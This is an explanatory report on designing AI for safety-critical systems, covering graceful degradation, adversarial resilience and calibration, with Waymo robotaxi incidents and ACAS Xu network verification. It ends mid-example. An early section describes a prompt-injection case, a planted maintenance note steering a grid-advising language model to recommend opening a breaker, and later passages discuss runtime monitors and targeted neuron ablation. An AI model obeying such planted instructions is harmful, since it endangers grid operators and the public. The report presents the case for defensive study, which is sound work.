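# Designing AI for critical systems: graceful degradation, adversarial resilience and calibrated uncertainty

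## What graceful degradation, adversarial resilience and calibrated uncertainty mean

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury, or serious damage to property or the environment. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, lists flight controls, ventilators, train brakes and power-grid control as examples. Decades of engineering have made some of these systems very dependable. At the 2022 accident rate, a person could take a commercial jet every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident. Engineers are now adding machine-learned components to safety-critical systems because these components can handle tasks and surroundings that hand-written software cannot. But they also make mistakes far more often than safety engineers are used to accepting.

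Robustness in critical systems consists of three properties. Graceful degradation is a planned loss of some functions under faults or bad conditions that keeps the remaining functions safe. Adversarial resilience is the ability to withstand adversarial inputs, which someone has chosen to make the model fail. Calibrated uncertainty means that a model's reported confidence matches how often it is right.

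A language model could advise the operator of a regional power grid. It would take in line loads, weather forecasts and maintenance notes, and recommend switching actions, each with a confidence figure. Here the model is the component, and the system is the model together with its sensors, software, fallbacks and people, including the operator.

Suppose a storm cuts off the readings from half the substations. To degrade gracefully, the system would have to detect the gap, stop recommending switching plans for the affected area, and leave the operator with simple overload alarms and written procedures. It should not produce a fluent, complete plan based on hour-old readings.

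Adversarial resilience means that the system stays safe under deliberate attack, even by someone who has studied its defences. For example, a contractor with a grudge might write a maintenance note telling the model to recommend opening a particular breaker. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material a language model reads and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A resilient system has to stay safe whatever the note contains. Calibrated uncertainty means that about nine in ten of the recommendations marked "90%" turn out to be right, during the storm as well as on quiet days.

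These properties depend on one another. If a low confidence score triggers the reduced mode, a badly calibrated model may never trigger it. An attacker who can raise the score can keep the system in full operation when it should have switched to the reduced mode.

### Faults, errors and failures

Reliability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech often treats as the same thing. This report uses the definitions that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues gave in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. In the grid example, the broken sensor is a fault, the wrong load figure in the database is an error, and the bad recommendation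 on the operator's screen is a failure of the advisory model. Many faults lie dormant, and many errors disappear before they do harm, for instance when a fresh reading overwrites the wrong one. When a component fails, its failure becomes a fault for whatever depends on it.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, traced this chain inside language models. They flipped bits in the calculations or stored weights of three open-weight models, one fault per trial, across thirteen tasks. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the earlier ones, so a single corrupted token can make the rest of the answer go wrong with no warning to the user. Faults did more damage when they occurred while the model was processing the prompt or producing its first token than when they occurred later.

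Avižienis and colleagues fit attacks into the same scheme as malicious external faults. An attack succeeds only if the system already has an internal fault it can exploit, which they call a vulnerability. The planted maintenance note is the external fault, and the model's tendency to follow instructions wherever they appear is the vulnerability. They define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, so the term covers both the storm and deliberate attacks.

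Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean that a system delivers no output at all. In discussions of AI, and in the rest of this report, the term means a wrong output delivered without any error signal, which they call an "unsignaled failure".

What should a system do once a fault has occurred? Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, sort the answers as follows:

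| Design | Does the function continue? | Performance | Is the state safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | At least normal | Yes |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Below normal | Yes |
| Fail-safe | No; the system moves to a defined condition | None | Yes |
| Fail-unsafe | Either | Any | No |

The "limp-home" mode of a car engine, which allows a trip to continue at reduced speed, is fail-degraded. The labels apply separately to a component and to the system it belongs to. If one of the two motors in an electronic steering system shuts itself off after a fault, that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply less but still enough to drive safely.

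Each label also holds only for a stated combination of faults, and a single uncovered combination makes it wrong as a description of the whole system. Stolte and colleagues found that earlier authors had used the terms loosely, and that some called a system "fail-operational" when it kept only a core function. Switching off is not always safe. A blank screen is a safe state for the grid adviser only if the operator can run the grid without the adviser.

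### Two senses of graceful degradation

The literature on neural networks uses "graceful degradation" for a property of the component, whose performance falls smoothly as damage grows. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) defines it as low sensitivity to internal faults rather than complete failure, and reserves "fault tolerance" for the stronger property of still performing to specification. Two later papers offer some support for the idea that networks degrade gracefully. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit*, proved a bound on the output error when a small random share of neurons stops working. Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, put each neuron of a small network on its own cheap microcontroller and reported that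 accuracy held with up to 15% of the neurons gone. Their network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons, so the result is more an illustration than evidence about large models.

Large language models can fail abruptly when the neurons they lose are chosen deliberately rather than at random. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to a model's input, ranked the neurons by how much their activity changed, and switched them off from the top of the list until the model's ability to predict text collapsed. In a model with 72 billion parameters and more than 1.1 billion neurons, switching off three was enough. When asked for the capital of France, one 70-billion-parameter model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with the first critical neuron off, 0.46 with two off, and 0.000005 with three off. This does not contradict the theorem about random losses, because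 Qin and colleagues searched for the most damaging neurons, but it shows that smooth decline under random damage does not protect a model against targeted damage.

In the second sense, graceful degradation means that the system moves to a reduced mode its designers specified in advance, such as the "slow service, limited service, emergency service" that Avižienis and colleagues give as examples. This sense matters most for safety, and the first does not guarantee it. A network could lose a tenth of its neurons with little effect, yet fail badly with all of them intact when given an input unlike anything in its training data.

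That situation is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tuned on and the data it receives in use. In a common case described by the National Academies, developers train a medical-imaging model on data from a university hospital, and another hospital with a very different mix of patients then uses it. Conditions that were rare in training become common, and the error rate rises. Tolerance of lost neurons doesn't help here, because no neuron has failed.

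### Average-case and worst-case robustness

One way to measure how well a model withstands disturbed inputs is by its average performance under each disturbance. In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) shift every input by a disturbance ε, run the whole system, and compute the expected cost of what it does. The disturbance passes if that expected cost stays below a limit *c*. The larger the set of disturbances that pass, the more robust the system.

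Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, define resilience by the worst case. A network is locally ε-resilient at an input *x* if its output stays the same, or similar, for every input *x′* less than ε away from *x*. It is globally resilient if this holds at every possible *x*.

Suppose a line-load reading can be slightly garbled in 10,000 ways, and exactly one of them leads the grid model to make a dangerous recommendation. If a noisy radio link garbles the reading, the dangerous version appears about once in 10,000 times and barely affects the model's average performance. An attacker who can choose the version can send the dangerous one every time. Average-case figures are therefore useful for estimating the effects of weather and wear, but close to useless for estimating the effects of an attack.

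In the classic demonstration, adding a pattern too faint for the human eye to see to a photograph of a school bus made the image classifier AlexNet label it an ostrich. The National Academies report that the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a well-established benchmark, is not much more than 70%. For some small networks, engineers can prove mathematically that no disturbance below a given size changes the answer, but these proofs do not scale to large networks. The worst-case definition also needs a measure of distance between inputs, which is difficult for language because a small edit can reverse the meaning. For example, inserting the word "not" into a maintenance note changes only four characters but reverses the instruction.

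### Calibration and discrimination

The National Academies define a component's confidence as well calibrated if claims made with probability *p* turn out true with frequency *p* in actual use. For example, if a system assigns 99% confidence to a set of possible destinations for a pedestrian, the true destination must be in that set 99% of the time.

Calibration is easily confused with discrimination, which is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. Suppose two grid models each make ten recommendations and get seven right.

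| | Confidence on the 7 right answers | Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | Average confidence | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 99% | 90% | 96.3% | 70% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated on these cases but has no discrimination. Its figure accurately reflects the overall error rate but doesn't show the operator which three recommendations to check. Model B discriminates perfectly, so checking everything below 95% would catch all three mistakes. But its probabilities are badly wrong, since none of the answers marked 90% was right. An operator who followed a sensible-sounding rule, such as checking everything below 80%, would check nothing.

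Model B is the easier one to repair. Platt scaling, one standard method, passes the raw scores through a curve with two adjustable parameters, and such a curve could push 90% down towards zero while leaving 99% high. No rescaling can help Model A, because it gives every case the same score. Discrimination is also what makes it useful for a system to answer only above a confidence threshold and hand over the rest, an approach known as selective prediction. (Ten cases are enough to show the arithmetic but not to establish calibration. A model with a true success rate of 70% would get exactly seven out of ten right only about 27% of the time.)

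Low confidence can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and from things the inputs do not reveal, as when a vehicle's cameras cannot see around a corner. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, usually too little training data. For the grid model, uncertainty about tomorrow's wind output is aleatoric and remains even with years of records, while uncertainty about demand during a kind of heatwave absent from those records is epistemic.

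Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty need different remedies. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty, and the National Academies suggest checking whether accuracy is still rising as the training set grows. If it is, more data will help. Aleatoric uncertainty calls for better sensors or for caution. The probabilities a classifier ordinarily produces reflect mostly aleatoric uncertainty. Estimating epistemic uncertainty takes extra methods, such as training several models and seeing where they disagree. Without such methods, a model may assign 99% probability to its prediction for an input unlike anything it was trained on. Calibration can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Engineers need comparatively little data to calibrate a model, but the data must resemble what the model will meet in use, so the probabilities from a model calibrated on ordinary days may be far off in a storm.

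### What makes language models different

Rueß and Burton describe traditional safety engineering as assuming that a human can take over, that the system's behaviour is deterministic and testable, that its operating context is well defined, and that a complete and correct specification is written before operation begins. Machine learning makes these assumptions harder to satisfy, and language models make most of them harder still.

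Safety engineers normally state an operating envelope, the conditions under which a system is meant to work. For a driver-assistance system, this might be motorways in daylight and good weather. A model that takes any text on any topic has no such natural boundary, so the range of conditions it may face is harder to characterize, as the National Academies observe.

Learned components also have no full specification. Engineers can write down what a brake controller must do for each input, but for a learned component, training examples serve as the specification, and they never cover every case. It is hard to say even in general terms what a correct answer to an arbitrary question is, so it is hard to say when the model has failed.

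These models can give different answers to the same prompt because they usually pick each token partly at random. Huang and colleagues had to turn this sampling off to distinguish the effects of a flipped bit from ordinary variation. Testers face the same problem, since a model that answers a prompt correctly once may answer it incorrectly on the next run.

Language models normally fail silently. A crashed program stops or returns an error code, but a language model's wrong answer is usually written as fluently as a right one, so the error has to be detected some other way.

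Finally, the models change often, as developers release new versions, retire old ones and alter the instructions and tools around them. The National Academies warn that small changes to training data, model parameters or configuration can have very large effects on system behaviour. A test result is evidence about the version tested, and it is unclear how far it applies after an update.

The committee judged in 2025 that language models were not yet ready for safety-critical use, and that existing verification methods could not scale to give meaningful guarantees for them. Models have become much more capable since then, but that does not remove the verification problem, which concerns what anyone can demonstrate about a model in advance.

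### Why the system is the thing to judge

An error rate of 5% is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, while safety standards can require failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The National Academies consider that gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. If a learned component can't be reliable enough by itself, the rest of the system has to compensate for its failures.

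The committee therefore separates learner-centric evaluation, which assesses the model, from application-centric evaluation, which assesses the whole system in the setting where people will use it. Most machine-learning research is learner-centric, and the National Academies call application-centric evaluation "largely a green field". They attribute part of the problem to a cultural divide between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers, who use different methods and standards and rarely talk to each other.

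Deglurkar and colleagues apply the system view to uncertainty, arguing that a confidence figure has meaning only through what the rest of the system does with it. They compared three versions of a driving planner. The first ignored the uncertainty in its forecast of another vehicle's movements, so even perfect calibration would make no difference to it. The second kept further away from that vehicle as uncertainty rose, and the third gave more weight to staying in its lane.

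Their method starts with a limit on the probability of a bad outcome for the whole system and works back to the component. For each combination of confidence and error, the designer multiplies how often it occurs by how often the rest of the system turns it into a bad outcome, then adds up the products. Suppose the grid model is wrong in 10% of cases, and an operator who trusts it lets half of those errors through. Bad outcomes then occur in 5% of cases. Now suppose the model makes just as many errors but marks eight out of ten of them as low-confidence, and the operator checks these and misses only one in twenty. The total falls to 2% × 0.5 + 8% × 0.05, or 1.4%.

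Designers can also add a runtime monitor, a separate check that can override the AI component or switch to a fallback. Rueß and Burton describe a design in which a monitor and a simpler, conventionally engineered controller run alongside the AI component, so safety no longer depends on it. This works well where engineers can state the safe limits precisely. It is harder where the monitor must recognize unfamiliar conditions, because doing so often relies on machine learning, which also makes errors. If the monitor in the grid control room uses the same telemetry as the model, a storm that corrupts the telemetry can make both fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

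## Robotaxis in a blackout and at freeway construction sites

Waymo, an Alphabet company, carries passengers in driverless cars. Two episodes show how these cars behave in conditions they cannot handle alone. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars stopped in the road and waited for human help that was slow to come. On freeways in 2026, cars drove into closed construction zones when they should have slowed down or stayed out.

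### What a driverless car does when it cannot go on

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, places, speeds and weather conditions in which it may drive itself. A company can widen the domain as its cars improve, as Waymo did when it began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It can also narrow the domain when a weakness is discovered. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps while engineers worked on a repair.

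A car also needs a safe way to stop when it cannot continue a trip. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation, calls the goal a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. This is easier to reach when a parking space or wide shoulder is available. A level 4 vehicle must reach this state without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the definition needs a minimum standard of safety for the stopped state. He adds that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a busy lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not.

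Such a car waits for remote assistance. It sends a question to an employee in an operations centre, who looks at the situation and replies, and the car continues to drive itself. Because each car needs help only occasionally, a small staff can serve a large fleet. Hospitals rely on similar economics when an AI system refers the scans it is uncertain about to radiologists.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

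A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area for at least some of the time between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases the software also asks remote assistance to confirm that the car may proceed, and the car stays stopped until someone answers. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the days after the blackout, that it had added these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. They also worked for the first hours of this blackout. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

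The city's version is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments as well. Together the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
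| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and replies slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stationary Waymo car on the route delays its arrival by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire unit on Grant Avenue; ten minutes later one is still on hold | SFMTA |
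| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars | Waymo |
| 6–8 pm | Reports of incidents involving driverless cars peak | SFMTA |

The substation incident happened more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog cannot explain every blocked vehicle. Suspending the service did little at first to clear the streets, because it prevented new trips but a car already stopped at a junction still needed a reply to its request or a retrieval crew.

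Waymo runs a telephone hotline for police and firefighters to call when a car blocks their way. According to SFMTA, the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives attributed the delays in both remote assistance and the hotline to the surge in requests, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The hotline was the backup for cars that remote assistance had failed to move, and the same event overloaded both.

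### Counting the stops

Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area. The regulator defines these as stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside assistance. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and crews or first responders retrieved it in the rest. Only 829 Waymo cars were in the area, an average of about two stops per car, although SFCTA described "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled.

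Waymo objected to treating the total as a measure of its effect on traffic. Some cars had stopped because of congestion, erratic drivers or another stationary vehicle, and some may not have needed the help they received. The company argued that only an expert review of each stop could settle that. The objection is reasonable, but the 96% figure has a similar weakness. It includes every stop that ended with the car driving on, whether that took two minutes or the car blocked a lane for forty. Waymo has not published the durations and locations that would show the difference, and it claims confidentiality for the detailed reports it gives the regulator.

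San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public-transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency considers the total a serious undercount because staff were too busy to write reports, and it acknowledges that its records can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. The filings also differ on how often first responders moved cars by hand, with Waymo aware of two cars and the city documenting at least four such incidents.

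### Why a shared fallback can fail all at once

A small calculation shows how waiting for a human can work well for one car but badly for a fleet. **The figures are invented**, since Waymo declined at the hearing to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars.

Suppose 400 cars share 20 remote agents and each answer takes half a minute, so the agents can give 40 answers a minute. On an ordinary day each car drives for 20 minutes between questions, so the fleet sends about 20 questions a minute. Half the agents are free at any moment, and an uncertain car moves again after about 30 seconds.

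In a blackout, each car meets a doubtful junction after every 4 minutes of driving. The fleet now needs far more than 40 answers a minute. With 400 cars sharing 40 answers a minute, each car gets one answer every 10 minutes. It spends 4 of those minutes driving and half a minute receiving its answer, which leaves 5.5 minutes in the queue. In general, for *N* cars, *c* agents, *s* minutes per answer and *T* minutes of driving between questions, the wait is roughly

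*W* = *Ns*/*c* − *T* − *s*

whenever that number is positive, ignoring random variation.

| Invented scenario | Driving time between questions | Agents | Wait in queue | Cars queuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 20 min | 20 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Blackout | 4 min | 20 | 5.5 min | 220 |
| Blackout, half as many questions | 8 min | 20 | 1.5 min | 60 |
| Blackout, twice as many agents | 4 min | 40 | 0.5 min | 40 |

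In the blackout, each car stops, requests help and waits, as it does on an ordinary day, but more than half the fleet is now standing in the road. The staffing estimate failed because it was based on the assumption that cars become uncertain independently of one another. If the fleet grew to 800 cars with the same 20 agents, even an ordinary day would use nearly all the agents' time, and the wait in a blackout would rise to 15.5 minutes.

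Real queues can perform worse than this because, as Smith points out, poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can create longer delays than the staff shortage alone would cause. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car at the back of a jam while the car at the front still waits, so nothing moves. Someone has to manage the jam as a whole to prevent this.

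### When stopping is the hazard

Stopping greatly reduces the harm a car can do by hitting something, but it can also shift risk to other people, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. The amount of risk depends on where the car stops, how long it stays there, and how many other cars have stopped nearby. A car that assesses only its own surroundings has little information about the last two. This is a practical argument for Smith's floor. For instance, a designer could require a car to clear a junction before it waits for an answer.

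Designers can also make a robotaxi too quick to move. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo disclosed that some of its cars had stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo also noted there that it equips its cars with features to avoid holding up buses. Designers who make a car less likely to stay stopped also have to make it better at recognizing when it must.

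Waymo's fixes for the blackout problem mostly reduce the number of confirmation requests from its cars. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now alerts staff, so they can act earlier. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context to cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. The company told the hearing that it had added a triage system for operational problems and more training for hotline staff.

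In the calculation above, halving the rate of requests cuts the queue from 220 cars to 60, so the approach makes sense. But it also means that agents check the cars less during an outage, when junctions are most disorderly. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often agents had been catching mistakes rather than approving what the car was about to do anyway. Waymo's filing gives no figures on this.

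The blackout setting also applies only to blackouts. Smith notes that if wireless networks had gone down too, the cars could have received no remote help. With earthquakes in mind, San Francisco's agencies asked the regulator to require emergency plans that expand with the fleet and to have companies test them in exercises with the city. California's 2026 rules for autonomous vehicles partly address these concerns. Sierra Daily News reported that local emergency officials may now declare a temporary restricted zone that cars must not enter and must leave if already inside. A car that waits for an agent's reply before moving could not comply with the order to leave.

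### Closed lanes on the freeway

The freeway incidents began in Phoenix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles through a software update.

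Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognize the construction zone. If the software does not recognize the zone, the trigger for degradation does not fire, so nothing prompts the car to slow down or ask for help, and the failure is silent. If the software recognizes the zone but gives more weight to something else, the trigger fires but another part of the system overrides it. For example, a car might steer through a gap in the cones to get away from a slow truck. Waymo said the cars in the Phoenix cases did not recognize the closures, but the "and/or" leaves open how many of the Bay Area cases were of each kind.

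The flooded-lane defect was different again, because those cars detected the water but responded too weakly. In the blackout, the cars noticed the dead signals and responded cautiously, but in a way that their human support could not keep up with. More remote staff would have helped there, but they can do little for a car that sends no request. A slow answer is also a bigger problem on a freeway, where a car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers almost 900 metres in the half-minute that an answer took in the calculation above.

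The June software addressed both causes by improving recognition of construction zones and ranking them higher relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they *might* be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Information about planned closures is valuable because it doesn't depend on the car's perception. Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June.

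Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes, and its next recall report listed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to the report as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

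California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that had entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and another that had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of the month the company still had no remedy beyond keeping them off freeways.

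Removing freeways from the operational design domain is a form of graceful degradation, since the cars continue to serve city streets. The restriction relies on a map boundary, so it works even when a car fails to recognize cones. But people have to decide to impose it, and in this case they did so only after repeated failures. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction.

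### Crash rates and incident reports

Waymo's safety record looks very different when measured by injuries. The company calculates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) reports these figures along with a caution from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, that Waymo continually changes its software and vehicles, so many of those miles were driven by cars somewhat different from its current ones.

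The crash figures and the DMV's findings are consistent. A crash rate measures average harm across all the fleet's driving, and it is good evidence about everyday hazards. It contains almost no information about the blackout, in which the harm came from delay. It also does not count the November construction-zone entries, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. Driving at speed into a lane where people are working is a near miss, and whether anyone is hurt depends partly on who happens to be standing there.

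Incident reports reveal such near misses and can show that a fault persists after a repair, but they are poor evidence of how often it occurs. The eleven entries in October and November can't be converted into a failure rate, because the number of closures that Waymo cars passed correctly is not public. There is also no comparable rate for human drivers, who sometimes drive into work zones too. When several cars enter the same closure, as seven did on 18 May, the failures are not independent, because the cars ran similar software and met similar conditions. Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", but their return after two software updates counts against that description. A low average crash rate could not show whether a known fault was under control, which is what the DMV had to judge.

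### A detector that becomes more cautious as images get worse

Degradation can begin before a car has definitely detected a problem. In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) built a pedestrian detector that becomes gradually more cautious as the camera image deteriorates. An object detector marks possible pedestrians and gives each a confidence score, and the software discards those below a threshold. Poor images lower the scores, so with a fixed threshold the software discards more detections of real people.

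The researchers, at the German Aerospace Center, considered these misses the most dangerous error because a second sensor can check a reported pedestrian, but there is no report to check when the detector misses one. They therefore accepted more false alarms in bad images to reduce misses.

Their runtime monitor measures twelve properties of each image, including brightness, contrast and sharpness. A small neural network called a normalizing flow, which learns how common different combinations of values are, then computes a score *L*. A high score means that the image's quality resembles that of the training images, which came from a set of 100,000 US driving photographs. The score sets the detector's threshold:

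threshold = ½ tanh(0.15 (*L* − 33)) + ½, up to a maximum of 0.7

An image scoring 36 or more keeps the ordinary threshold of 0.7. At a score of 33 the threshold is 0.5, and at 23 it is just under 0.05, so the detector reports almost anything that might be a person. Kees and colleagues set the midpoint of 33 near the median score of the training images, so this sliding scale lowers the threshold for more than half of images of ordinary quality, not only in emergencies.

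The monitor detected all six problems added to test images: darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a shutter fault. The variable threshold was then applied to two detectors, YOLO and DETR. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported pedestrians that are real.

| Detector | Recall, fixed threshold | Recall, variable threshold | Precision, fixed threshold | Precision, variable threshold |
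|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 0.428 | 0.474 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| DETR | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.366 | 0.349 |

(All figures are averages per image.) With YOLO, recall improved on 377 images and precision fell on 25. Little precision was lost for the recall gained because, at the fixed threshold, nearly all the pedestrians YOLO reported in poor images were real, but it missed many others. The gain is still modest. Even with the variable threshold, YOLO missed more than half the pedestrians in an average image, so a car would also need other sensors or a lower speed.

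Kees and colleagues acknowledge that with a completely corrupted image, the detector would always report a pedestrian ahead and the car would never set off. Fog over a city could lower the threshold in every car at once and leave many of them stopped in the road, as in the blackout. The monitor also measures only overall image quality. A sharp daylight image of an unfamiliar arrangement of cones could score well, leave the threshold unchanged and not prompt the car to slow down.

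## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Waymo learned from further incidents that its software updates had not fixed the construction-zone fault. For some small neural networks, engineers can instead use formal verification to prove before use how the network will respond to every input in a stated range. One of the most studied examples is a set of research networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

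### From a lookup table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu was designed to look up its advice in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a grid of 120 million possible encounters between two aircraft, with scores for five advisories at each point. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.

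The table holds 600 million numbers and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after its designers reduced it from hundreds of gigabytes. It would have to shrink below about 120 megabytes to fit on existing aircraft computers, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage to 2.4 megabytes. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a network can be numerically close to the table and still recommend a different turn. Trained with an ordinary error measure, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. A measure that penalized errors likely to change the ranking raised this to 90–94%. In millions of simulated encounters with noisy sensors, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, because its scores vary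 smoothly instead of jumping between grid points.

Researchers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values) determine which network runs. Each one has five inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| *ρ* | Distance to the other aircraft, the "intruder" | Feet |
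| *θ* | Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | Radians |
| *ψ* | Heading of the intruder, relative to own heading | Radians |
| *v*<sub>own</sub> | Own speed | Feet per second |
| *v*<sub>int</sub> | Intruder's speed | Feet per second |

Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and produces five scores, one per advisory. The lowest score marks the best advisory.

### How Reluplex proves a property

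Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so simulations can't rule out a bad advisory somewhere between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove ten properties of the networks instead. One of them is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". As a constraint, this is:

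if 1500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*<sub>own</sub> ≥ 980 and *v*<sub>int</sub> ≥ 960,
then the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five.

The program Reluplex checks the property by searching for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the conditions on the inputs but for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If the search shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

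The hidden units make this search difficult. Each one computes a weighted sum *z* of the values from the previous layer and outputs max(0, *z*), a function called a ReLU. A unit is active if *z* is positive and inactive otherwise. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, and the standard simplex algorithm can determine whether they have a solution. But 300 units have 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of states, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

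Reluplex avoids trying most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, temporarily allows them to be inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive, only after the same unit has needed five repairs. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit could take, which often determines a unit's state without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the narrowed ranges determined the states of all the others.

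A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the idea:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*), *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>

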